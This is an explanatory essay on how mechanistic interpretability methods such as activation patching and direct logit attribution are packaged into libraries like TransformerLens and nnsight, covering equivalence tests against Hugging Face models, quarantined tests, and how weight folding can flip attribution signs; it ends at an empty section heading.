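# What is lost when interpretability research code becomes a reusable library

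## Interpretability libraries and the tests they can carry

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers a model produces internally while it processes an input, change some of them, and try to work out which parts of the model are responsible for a given behaviour. A new method usually begins as scripts that its inventors write for one paper, along with the experiments that test it. If the method becomes popular, somebody packages it as a software library, and other researchers install the library instead of rewriting the scripts.

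A library may include an interpretability method but omit the experiments that gave people a reason to believe its results. It may also include checks that the original scripts never had. The word "test" can refer to quite different things, so it helps to distinguish them before asking what a library has lost or gained.

### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. As the computation moves up the stack, the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its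 own. Both blocks read the residual stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream once the attention block has added its part. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. Any vector that the model computes along the way is an activation.

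Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits them into one contribution from each MLP, one from each attention head (an attention block contains several heads working in parallel) and one from the input itself. A researcher can therefore measure how much a particular head directly raised the score of a particular word. But a head can also affect the score indirectly, because a later head reads its output, and to find that out the researcher has to change something and see what happens.

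### Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the usual form of activation patching with a factual prompt. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model holds the information that the sentence is about the Colosseum, the researcher first runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the activation at one chosen place, say the MLP output of one layer, with the one from the Louvre run and lets the computation continue. If the logit for "Paris" goes up and the logit for "Rome" goes down, that activation carried information about the landmark, and the rest of the model used it. Repeating the swap at every layer gives a rough map of where the model holds this information.

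Ablation is less specific than patching. The researcher replaces the activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks whether the prediction gets worse. But the activation carries many things at once: the sentence is in English, it states a fact about a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation may harm the prediction by destroying any of these. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes the landmark and keeps the rest fixed. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. The meaning of a patching result therefore depends on which pair of prompts the researcher uses.

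Both techniques need access to the model while it runs, which hooks provide. A hook is code that the researcher attaches to a point in the model to read or replace the activation there. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a hook can be any Python function that returns a tensor (an array of numbers) of the right shape. The notebook uses one to zero out a single attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a much-studied language model. This raises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from 3.999 to 5.453 on one sentence.

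### What the libraries do

PyTorch, the framework that runs most of these models, already has hooks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compares an experiment written in plain PyTorch with the same experiment written in the NNsight library. The experiment forces three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, so that the model completes "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie". The intervention takes six lines in PyTorch and three in NNsight. The larger gain is that researchers can keep the experiment separate from the code that runs the model, since running a model across several machines is a serious engineering job. Libraries also handle small chores that are easy to get wrong. In TransformerLens, a hook can stay attached after a run that ends in an error and alter the next run without warning, so the library supplies a command that clears all hooks.

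Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, which grew out of an earlier library called EasyTransformer in 2022. He wrote it after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, because he was frustrated with the available open-source tools. His core design principle was to support exploration by keeping the gap between having an idea and seeing a result as small as possible. The library now loads more than 9,000 open models and gives their activations consistent names. Since version 3, it has loaded the models with their original weights by default.

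nnsight, the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, wraps an existing PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary Python inside a "trace" block, and nnsight runs that code interleaved with the model's own computation, either on the user's machine or on a shared remote service called NDIF.

Lens packages are narrower. A lens translates an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix as if the model had stopped at that layer. Other lenses first apply a matrix that must be fitted for each model, so their packages may include pre-fitted matrices. For example, the *jacobian lens* folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face holds lenses fitted with Anthropic's Jacobian Lens library.

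### Equivalence, execution and faithfulness

An equivalence test checks whether the library's version of a model and the original produce matching outputs for the same input. The need for this test depends on how the library gets its model. TransformerLens originally reimplemented each architecture in its own code. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that this gives researchers a uniform interface but can introduce small numerical differences from the real model. Wrapping the original code, as nnsight does, avoids this problem, but researchers then have to deal with every naming quirk and later change in that code.

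An execution check tests whether the experiment's code read or changed the activation the researcher intended, with the expected shape. The check is needed because mistakes here are easy to miss. The text of the TransformerLens notebook says the ablation above removes head 7, but the code sets the head index to 8. The layer has twelve heads, so both numbers are valid, the tensor has the same shape either way, and the loss rises as a reader would expect. nnsight's package page has a similar slip. Its one-line logit lens is meant to "decode a middle layer", but the code takes the output of the last layer, so the answer it prints (" Paris", for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower) is the model's ordinary prediction. A check on shapes alone would catch neither slip. Both are harmless in a tutorial, but similar slips could compromise a research result.

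A faithfulness test checks whether an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Usually the researcher intervenes on the model and sees whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Activation patching is one such intervention, but not every use of it tests faithfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, where researchers sweep over components to find ideas, from confirmatory patching, where they check a stated hypothesis about a circuit (a subset of components that together produce a behaviour). The code for the two can look almost identical, so a library's patching function can be used to build a faithfulness test but isn't one by itself.

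An analysis can pass any reasonable equivalence test and execution check and still be wrong about the model. Huang and Chang (2025) give a clear example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid until it made no errors on the test images. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a CLS token that gathers information about the whole image for the final answer. Huang and Chang then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, to recover the total count from the tokens that cover an object. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate.

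A researcher who stopped there and concluded that the model counts by consulting those tokens could be wrong, even if the code loaded the right model and fetched the right activations. When Huang and Chang patched an object token from an image with two shapes into an image with one, the prediction did not change in those final layers. In the middle layers, where the probes did much worse, the same patch changed the answer from one to two. They found this pattern across 20 pairs of images. A plausible reason is that attention seems to have stopped carrying information from the object tokens to the CLS token by the final layers, so the model no longer uses the count that a probe can still find there.

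This is one small model and a synthetic task, so it cannot show how often such mismatches occur. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It breaks activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. It then ranks the features once by their weight in a probe and once by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Many of the features the probe relied on turned out to be readouts, with little sign that they drove the behaviour. Some features did influence both the probe and the model, so a probe is not always misleading, but a researcher cannot tell from its weights alone whether it is.

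### What can happen to a test

When code moves from a paper into a library, or from one version of a library to the next, the maintainers may ship a test for a while and then remove it, keep it but switch it off by default, or leave it in the research repository and package only the method. Somebody may also add a test that the earlier code lacked.

The first three support different complaints, so they should not be lumped together as loss. If libraries shed tests as they mature, we should find tests that were removed from the package or no longer run automatically. A test that stayed in the research repository doesn't count, because the library never had it. The effect on the user may be much the same, but the remedy differs. Restoring a default takes one line of code, whereas turning a paper's experiment into a general function may take months, if it can be done at all.

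Comparing two versions of a library is also not enough to show that a test has been lost, since the test could have moved to another library. This happened with a feature, though not a test, when version 2.0 of TransformerLens dropped its component for sparse autoencoders, which the maintainers were moving to another library, SAELens.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how nnsight can check tensor shapes and data types while it assembles an experiment, before the model runs. The current package lists a separate call, scan(), for inspecting shapes, which protects only the users who know it exists and remember to use it.

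Research code can be left behind when the library it depends on changes. One example is the code for a well-known study of indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and stops just before naming who Mary gives the milk to, the model should continue with "John". Arthur Conmy and Alex Variengien published the study's code as a separate codebase built on EasyTransformer, which has since had several breaking changes. Experiments in such a repository stay public, but they may need repair before they run on the current library.

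Libraries sometimes add tests. Dumas built nnterp as a thin layer over nnsight, and it runs a set of checks every time a user loads a model. One confirms that an intervention changes the output at all. Dumas describes them as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees". They only check execution, so passing them doesn't make an explanation of the model's behaviour more credible.

### Why faithfulness tests are hard to package

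An equivalence test compares results against the output of the original model, so maintainers can write it once and run it on every model that the library loads. Execution checks are nearly as portable, since the expected shape of a tensor does not depend on the research question. A faithfulness test on an ordinary trained model has no known answer to compare against, because nobody knows the true mechanism in advance. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore supplies specially trained transformers that contain a known circuit, so that researchers can measure whether their methods find it.

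Could a library not simply include the formula? Barez and colleagues give one for the necessity of a set of components S for a behaviour B:

Necessity(S, B) = 1 − (average of M with S replaced) ÷ (average of M with the model intact)

Here M is a measure of performance, the averages run over prompts that exercise the behaviour, and "replaced" means that the activations of S are swapped for reference values. A competent programmer could add this function to a library in an afternoon, but the user has the harder job of supplying its inputs.

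S is the hypothesis, and it comes from the experiment. The right way to intervene can depend on it as well. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. They call a prompt that produces the behaviour clean and an altered version that does not corrupted. If C needs both inputs, copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, since B is still corrupted. Copying either component's corrupted activation into the clean run disrupts the behaviour and so reveals that component. If C needs only one input, copying either clean activation into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, but corrupting either one in the clean run has no effect because the other is enough. A library that adopted one direction of patching as its standard test would miss A and B in one of these two cases.

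Patching also requires prompts, which the user has to write. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) criticizes patching because writing templates and contrasting examples for each task takes a great deal of human effort, and the results vary with the template. The TransformerLens notebook shows how much of this work falls to the user. Patching the John and Mary task meant writing a second prompt in which John gives the milk, naming the right and wrong answers, and choosing the difference between their logits as the measure. That difference is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, and the notebook rescales every patched result so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The library only stored the activations and ran the hooks. Somebody studying arithmetic or refusals would keep those two functions and rewrite everything else, and, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress,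 the result would hold only for the kind of prompts used.

The choice of measure and reference values can also change the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that switching from logits to probabilities can change the order in which components rank by importance. They also describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable. A default setting would have made one side's choices look official without settling the dispute.

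Finally, a score needs a baseline. A hypothetical necessity score of 0.6 would mean little if a random set of components of the same size scored 0.5. Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison. It matters because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports, several popular kinds of analysis, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A library could help more here than the rest of the argument suggests. Drawing random components, or rerunning an analysis on an untrained copy of the model, requires no theory of the behaviour under study, so a maintainer could write that code once for all users.

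Benchmarks go further and package whole experiments, including the prompts and measures. They assess how well a method performs on the benchmark's own tasks. A researcher who applies the same method to a new model and a new behaviour still has to write the prompts and choose the comparison.

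## Checking that the library runs the original model

If a library's version of a model computes something slightly different from the model the developers released, even a carefully designed experiment produces results about the wrong model. TransformerLens has tried two ways of exposing a model's internals, and they cause errors in different places.

### Rewriting a model and wrapping it

The reimplementation in versions 1 and 2 was a single general transformer, a class called HookedTransformer, with a hook at every point a researcher might care about. To add an architecture, a contributor had to reproduce its peculiarities inside the library and convert the released weights to fit. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the current version, calls the single implementation "a beautiful design in theory" but says that each new architecture took a lot of work and that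 any departure from the Hugging Face version could hide a bug. (Besides hosting models, Hugging Face publishes a code library called Transformers, and researchers usually treat the implementations there as the originals.)

Such departures are easy to make, because a transformer depends on many small conventions. For example, many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the vectors that attention heads compare. Some models pair each number with its neighbour, while others pair numbers in the first half of the vector with numbers in the second half. The speed of the rotation also varies. Code that gets these details wrong still runs, and its tensors still have the right shapes. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected the rotation base for the Llama 3.1 models.

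Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, a class that runs Hugging Face's own code. Somebody writes an adapter for each architecture, and every model with that architecture uses it. The adapter records where the embedding, attention blocks and MLPs are in the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks with uniform names to them.

A wrapper can produce different results from the model inside it. Researchers often want values that Hugging Face's attention code doesn't return, so in places the bridge has to compute attention itself. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* documents a component that "reimplements attention" for one family of models so that hooks can fire at each stage. Only a few components are now rewritten, but they can still contain the same kind of mistake as before. An adapter can also fail to copy a setting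 from the Hugging Face configuration, leaving the rest of the library without it.

A wrapper also reproduces any faults in the code it wraps. In *Bug Report* (2026), the user atbolsh described a fault in Hugging Face's code for a Gemma 4 model. Adding exactly seven filler tokens before a prompt that mixed text with other media changed the model's top prediction, but adding slightly more or fewer did not. A wrapper around that code would have the same fault, and its outputs would still match Hugging Face's exactly.

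### How the comparison works

Equivalence tests usually summarise the comparison as the largest absolute difference between the two sets of logits:

δ = max |z(library) − z(Hugging Face)|

where z is a logit and the maximum runs over every position in the prompt and every token in the vocabulary. The details of the setup matter. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who write adapters, recommends 32-bit precision on both sides, no dropout (the random zeroing of activations used in training), and "eager" attention, which computes each step separately instead of using a faster combined routine.

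Some difference is normal because computers round, and the order of operations affects the rounding. With the recommended settings, δ is typically below 0.00005, and the guide treats a value of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. The normal range extends to 0.0005 with a common fused attention routine, and to 0.01 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. A tolerance copied from one setting to another could therefore miss bugs or flag harmless rounding.

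When the two models' outputs differ only slightly, the cause could be a bug or rounding error. TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the project's guide for developers, gives an easy way to tell them apart, which is to rerun both models in 64-bit precision. Rounding error then shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, but an error from a bug stays about the same size because extra precision doesn't correct a wrong formula.

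The choice of prompt matters as much as the tolerance. The debugging guide's sample script uses a single token, and the guide advises contributors to start there, then try five to ten tokens, then longer texts. Most adapter bugs show up with one token, but RoPE mistakes, which are among the most common faults on the guide's list, cannot affect the logits until the prompt has at least two. With only one token, all of a head's attention weight falls on it, whatever the rotary code does.

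### Mixture-of-experts models

Small errors usually stay small, but mixture-of-experts models are an exception. Each layer in these models has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the top few. Mixtral, for instance, uses two of its eight experts. Suppose the second-placed expert for some token scores 0.5001 and the third-placed scores 0.5000. A rounding error of 0.0002 can swap them, and the token then passes through a different set of weights. This changes the layer's output abruptly, and the change carries through to later layers.

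TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests on Mixtral in half precision, the standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits was around 0.002, compared with the default model. This figure measures spread, so it should not be compared with the limits on δ above, which apply to the largest difference. A few tokens with a swapped expert could have errors much larger than 0.002 without changing the standard deviation much.

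The documentation suggests using higher numerical precision or loading the model without the optional weight processing. Both make swaps rarer, but swaps can still happen when two scores are nearly tied. Researchers who patch activations in such a model would be sensible to check whether the router chose the same experts in both versions before interpreting a small effect.

### Mismatches in version 2

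The public record from late 2024 and early 2025 contains a good many concrete mismatches. Several would have passed the simple test above.

When a researcher runs prompts of different lengths as one batch, the shorter ones need filler tokens, called padding. If the padding goes on the left, the real words move to later positions unless the code corrects the position numbers. Users of Hugging Face's library run into this problem too. On its forum, wangkuiyi reported in *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer* that adding four filler tokens before "Hello, my dog is cute" changed GPT-2's continuation to a string of hellos. Someone replied that the user has to keep each word's position number fixed.

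A user reported that TransformerLens's padding side was inconsistent with Hugging Face's. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, an index of the project's tracker, shows the report (number 801) still open in February 2025, along with a proposed fix for code that always padded on the right when the user had not chosen a side. HookedTransformer's constructor defaulted to "right" in January 2025, but the developers had removed the fixed default by May 2026.

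Batching caused further problems in software built on TransformerLens. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave different results for a batch of prompts than for the same prompts run one at a time. A proposed change to TransformerLens fixed this for left padding in the library itself, but the discrepancy reappeared in ReplacementModel, the class louislichen wanted to use. Most researchers batch their prompts for speed, but an equivalence test on one unpadded prompt can't detect this fault, and a test of TransformerLens alone doesn't cover packages built on it.

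Other mismatches arose in the input, before the model ran. By default, TransformerLens put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of each prompt, even for models that don't expect one. The developers switched this off for the Bloom family in version 2.9 and for Qwen models in 2.11. Comparing the two models on identical token numbers would not reveal this mismatch, because it occurs when the prompt is converted to those numbers. Version 2.9 also fixed a problem that made Bloom models produce strange text when they reused stored computations during generation.

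Gemma 2's layers alternate between local attention, which covers only the last few thousand tokens, and global attention, which covers all the preceding text. In an issue labelled "implementation-inaccuracy", a user asked whether TransformerLens had the two in the wrong order. If it did, most equivalence tests would have missed the error because they use short prompts, and local and global attention are identical until the text is longer than the local window.

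The developers knew that the library had an accuracy problem. In the release note for version 2.2.0, reproduced on the site Safety CLI, they promised better accuracy "across the board" and urged everyone to update. Version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's library. The developers wrote in the TransformerLens release notes that version 2.10.0, which piwheels' *transformer-lens* dates to 14 December 2024, "greatly improves model implementation accuracy".

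Much of version 2.10 is devoted to removing einsum, a compact notation for multiplying and summing tensors. Nine of the listed items remove it from various parts of the code, including the main attention computation. An einsum and the matrix multiplication that replaces it are mathematically the same operation, but they may add numbers in a different order and so round differently, and the differences accumulate over dozens of layers. The notes give no figure for the improvement in any model. More fixes followed, with version 2.15.0 fixing compatibility with Llama 3.3 70B and 2.15.1 making another repair to Llama's rotary embeddings.

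A paper's original experiment with version 2.1 of the library and a replication with version 2.10 may have used slightly different models under the same name. The difference will rarely matter for a large effect, but it might for a ranking of attention heads whose scores nearly tie.

### The tests that came with version 3

Equivalence testing predates the bridge. Version 2.8.1, for example, added a notebook for comparing the logits of two models. But version 3.0 made the comparison a routine part of adding an architecture. Larson describes a new suite that checks each adapter's outputs against the underlying Hugging Face model, and everyone who contributes a new adapter has to go through it.

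The contributing guide requires each adapter to have structural tests that load no weights and a parity test that loads a real model and compares its logits with Hugging Face's. If no small enough model exists, the contributor may leave out the parity test and say so. A separate program, verify_models, then tests the model in several phases. The first compares its computation with Hugging Face's, and the model must score 100%. The next two check that hooks fire and gradients flow, and that optional weight processing works. To pass each of these, the model needs a score of 75% and agreement on logits and loss. A last phase, for ordinary language models, scores the quality of generated text. A low score adds a note to the record but never fails the model.

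In July 2026, the project added adapters for dozens of architectures in one sweep, and the commit messages provide unusually good evidence of how well this checking works. The messages, collected in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, list Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as co-author and describe plainly what went wrong.

Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rotates neighbouring pairs of numbers, but the bridge's recomputed attention assumed Llama's different pairing, so its logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. A shift of that size in one token's logit relative to another's changes the odds between them by a factor of about 800,000. The developers measured the difference, as an equivalence test is meant to do, and corrected the code while adding the adapter.

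Another fault, in shared code, had left the bridge's wrappers permanently in training mode, so the recomputed attention randomly discarded information on each run for any model with nonzero dropout. The fault became apparent because the small test model for a new architecture happened to have dropout set to 0.1.

Small test models can miss errors, as happened with the AFMoE architecture. A tiny version with random weights passed. When the developers loaded a real six-billion-parameter model, three of the four phases also passed, but with weight processing switched on, the loss was 10.87 instead of 2.34. The processing merges the learned scales of the normalisation layers into neighbouring matrices, which changes what the model computes in this architecture. The tiny model may have passed because untrained normalisation layers usually have scales of one, so merging them has no effect.

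In two further cases, the relevant check existed but did not run. Turning on the same processing made some GLM models crash and made StarCoder2 produce slightly wrong probabilities. A code review flagged the problem. The verification program had missed it because the only checks that exercise this mode compare against the old HookedTransformer, and the developers had run the sweep with that comparison switched off. Larson says the project intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, so the checks will then need a different reference.

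### Supported models and verified models

The bridge was built partly because version 2 had grown slowly. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, raised money for it on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, complaining in his proposal that every new architecture had to be reimplemented and verified. He later reported "hypothetical support for almost 5k models" in the test version, compared with 200 in version 2. When version 3.0 was released in April 2026, it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The model count reached 15,585 on 7 July, and by about September the project advertised more than 140 architecture families on its front page.

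A model counts as "supported" here if an adapter exists for its architecture. After the July sweep, 1,109 models had been verified, about 7% of those supported. Models with the same architecture run the same code, so a pass for one is decent evidence for the others. It is not conclusive, because the contributing guide warns that closely related models routinely differ in how they treat the beginning-of-sequence token.

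The developers verified models on ordinary processors at full precision, which limited them to models of up to around ten billion parameters. Several families with only larger members, such as MiniMax-M2 and Llama 4, have passed only as tiny stand-ins, which can hide problems, as the AFMoE case shows. Many of these families are mixture-of-experts models, which amplify small errors the most.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* is a public table that gives each model's status and the date of its verification. Users need to check the table because the function that lists supported models includes unverified ones by default, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module* documents. The date matters because the project verifies large models in separate runs, not as part of its ordinary automated tests. After restructuring many adapters in July, the developers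 re-verified only a sample of models.

A user can compare the bridge with the Hugging Face model without holding both in memory at once. They can save the Hugging Face model's logits for a few long and padded prompts, unload it, then load the bridge and compare its logits on the same prompts.

Larson, a software engineer who began contributing in autumn 2025, took over from Meyer as primary maintainer in February 2026. The announcement says Meyer needed "to take a step back" but gives no reason. It credits Meyer with much of the bridge's design.

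### The older class loses some of its tests

HookedTransformer lost the use of some of its existing tests while the bridge was gaining new ones. According to the contributing guide in June 2026, HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, which load full models and check their behaviour end to end, were in quarantine, so changes to the class's internals would be merged "essentially untested at the acceptance level".

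TransformerLens' *Test Quarantines*, the project's inventory of skipped tests, lists three test files that are skipped entirely. They cover HookedTransformer and its two sister classes, one for encoder models such as BERT and one for encoder-decoder models such as T5. The stated reason is "CI test pollution". CI, or continuous integration, runs tests automatically whenever somebody proposes a change, and pollution means that one test leaves something behind that alters the result of another. The inventory suggests a fault in how the tests share models or in the order of imports. The developers switched the tests off because of this interference, not because they had caught HookedTransformer giving wrong answers, but the tests can't catch wrong answers while they are off.

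The tests are switched off but still in the repository. The maintainers evidently dislike this, since their rules forbid skipping a test just to make the automated checks pass, and the inventory calls the three files a significant gap and a priority. That month, *Fixed SVD interpreter test* (has9800, 2026) restored some other skipped tests by replacing the models they relied on and deleting the commands that allowed them to be skipped.

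The project also publishes test coverage figures. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* (2025), created on 21 January 2025, gives 77% for HookedTransformer.py, which then had 741 statements. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), created on 9 May 2026, gives 66% for the same file, which had grown to 827 statements.

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Both reports also track whether each condition in the code has been both true and false, and the percentage combines the two measures. It doesn't measure whether the tests check the results. A test that runs GPT-2 and checks only that there is some output covers the same lines as one that compares every logit with Hugging Face's. The figure also covers only one file, and the attention and MLP code, where errors such as rotary embedding mistakes occur, is in other files.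 A fall from 77% to 66% is therefore a reason to ask which tests stopped running, but it does not show that the model's outputs became less accurate.

The quarantine may not explain the whole fall in coverage, because the file also grew by 86 statements, and new code without tests lowers the percentage. If the tests still ran everything they had run in January 2025 but none of the additions, coverage would be about 0.77 × 741 ÷ 827, or 69%. This calculation is rough because the percentage includes conditions as well as statements, but it suggests that growth explains most of the fall and that the tests also stopped running some code they used to run.

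The reports show that some of that code handled ALiBi, the position scheme that Bloom models use. The tests ran a HookedTransformer with ALiBi in January 2025 but not in May 2026. By then they had also stopped building models with the merged form of RMS normalisation, which Llama-style models use. TransformerLens' *Tests*, the project's rules for its test suite, lists GPT-2 and Bloom-560m as the full models that the acceptance tests load. If the three files were already turned off on 9 May, that would explain why the tests no longer ran ALiBi.

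The inventory does not record when the quarantine began. A contributor was still repairing tests in two of the three files early in 2026, which suggests that the quarantine started later, but it could have started before or after 9 May. The quarantine probably accounts for part of the fall in coverage. Measuring coverage with the three files re-enabled would show how much.

As of September 2026, the test rules still referred contributors to the quarantine inventory and did not mention the acceptance files running again. HookedTransformer remains usable throughout version 3, and the TransformerLens migration guide sets no hard deadline for moving existing projects to the bridge. Researchers who keep an old notebook on HookedTransformer are therefore relying on code that has lost its end-to-end tests. The class also processes weights by default, so they don't match Hugging Face's.

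## How a changed weight default alters direct logit attribution

When loading a model, HookedTransformer by default rewrites the weights into a form that is easier to analyse, while the bridge leaves them unchanged. The model makes the same predictions either way, but a script for direct logit attribution, one of the most common analyses in the field, can give opposite results with the two.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

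Direct logit attribution relies on each logit being a sum of contributions from the model's components. The researcher multiplies each component's output by a token's unembedding vector (that token's column of the unembedding matrix) and treats the result as the component's contribution to the token's logit. In the John and Mary task, the natural vector to use is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", so a positive score means that the component raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". One run of the model gives a score for every component, whereas patching needs a separate run for each, so researchers often start with direct logit attribution.

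The complication is layer normalisation, which comes between the final stream and the unembedding:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x))/σ + β

Here mean(x) is the average of the entries of x, and σ is their standard deviation. The vectors γ and β are learned in training and have one entry per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write cᵢ for the output of component i, and u for the difference between the unembedding vectors of tokens A and B. The difference between the two logits is then

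z(A) − z(B) = Σᵢ [γ ⊙ (cᵢ − mean(cᵢ))]·u / σ + β·u + b(A) − b(B)

where b is the unembedding bias, if the model has one. Each term in the sum is one component's contribution. They all share the same σ, because the model computes it once, from the whole stream. Llama-style models use RMS normalisation, which does not subtract the mean and has no β. It still has γ, so the problem below affects those models too.

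### Folding and centring

Multiplying x by γ and then by u gives the same number as multiplying x by γ ⊙ u. A library can therefore move γ out of the normalisation layer and into the unembedding matrix once, before any analysis, and similarly move β into the unembedding bias. TransformerLens calls this folding, and it leaves every logit unchanged apart from rounding. The layer is left with "just the 'center and normalise' part", in the words of a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py*. The library also folds the normalisation layers before each attention block and MLP. The outputs of those layers then lack their γ, so they differ from the outputs in the original model.

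In the first of two forms of centring, the library subtracts the mean from everything that writes to the residual stream. Suppose a component writes (1, 1, 1) and u = (1, 1, 0). Their dot product is 2, although the component contributes nothing to the logits because layer normalisation subtracts the mean. After centring, the component writes zeros and its score is correctly zero. The model's output stays the same because every layer that reads the stream would have removed the mean anyway.

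In the second form, the library centers the unembedding matrix by subtracting its average over the vocabulary. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 2 become 1, −1 and 0. The shift would change the probabilities in a model such as Gemma 2, which squashes its logits with a tanh function, so TransformerLens skips this step for such models and logs a warning.

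Version 2 of TransformerLens folded and centred the weights whenever a user loaded a model. In version 3, the bridge does neither until the user calls enable_compatibility_mode(), which by default applies the same processing as version 2.

### A contribution that changes sign

Take a model whose residual stream has only three dimensions, and a component that writes c = (2, −1, −1). Let σ = 1, γ = (0.5, 2, 1) and u = (1, 1, 0). The entries of c already average zero, so subtracting the mean does nothing. A researcher who multiplies c by u gets

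c·u = 2 − 1 + 0 = 1

and concludes that the component favours token A. But the model scales c by γ before the unembedding:

(γ ⊙ c)·u = (1, −2, −1)·(1, 1, 0) = −1

So the component favours token B by the same amount. The researcher's one-line calculation would have been right with folded weights, because the library would have supplied γ ⊙ u = (0.5, 2, 0) instead of u.

These numbers are contrived. If γ had the same value in every dimension, leaving it out would rescale all the contributions equally and wouldn't change their order. The more γ varies across dimensions, the more the ranking can change. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes attributions from raw weights as "different (wrong)", but gives no figures for how far off they are in real models.

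### Which functions include γ

The bridge exposes the unembedding matrix under its old name and shape, W_U, so an old script can run on it without an error. The function that looks up a token's unembedding vector returns the raw column. Its documentation warns that the results "will be misleading" without folding, but the function does not check whether the weights are folded.

Most attribution scripts also use ActivationCache, the class that stores a run's activations. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) reproduces its code as of June 2026. The main attribution function, logit_attrs, centres each component's output, divides it by the σ stored during the run and multiplies it by the unembedding vector. It never applies γ, which was fine as long as the unembedding vector already contained γ. Several functions that split up the stream have an option called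 apply_ln, which usually leaves out γ too, although its name suggests the whole of layer normalisation.

| Function | Applies γ itself? | Result with raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| logit_attrs | No | γ is missing |
| decompose_resid, stack_head_results and get_full_resid_decomposition, with apply_ln on | No | γ is missing once the user multiplies by W_U |
| accumulated_resid, with apply_ln on, up to the final layer | Yes | Correct for a logit lens, but the results do not add up to the logit |

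The last function differs because it passes each vector through the model's own final normalisation layer, which still holds γ when the weights are raw. The developers wrote this path for the logit lens. It computes a new σ for every vector, so it cannot divide one logit among several components.

Some of these functions may fail on a bridge, which would be better than returning a wrong number. According to a comment in the class, its helper methods need HookedTransformer's internal structure, although the developers have adapted at least one of them to work with a bridge too. The coverage report also shows that the tests never ran the shared normalisation function on a model with RMS normalisation, so they could not have caught a fault in it that affects only Llama-style models.

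Hand-written analyses go wrong in the same way. A script that multiplies a component's cached output by W_U omits γ unless γ is already folded into W_U or the script applies it separately. Sending each component separately through the final normalisation layer does include γ, but it gives each component its own σ and adds β once per component. A researcher who wants to keep the raw weights can split up the stream with apply_ln on and take the dot product of each component with γ ⊙ u.

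### Reasons for the new default

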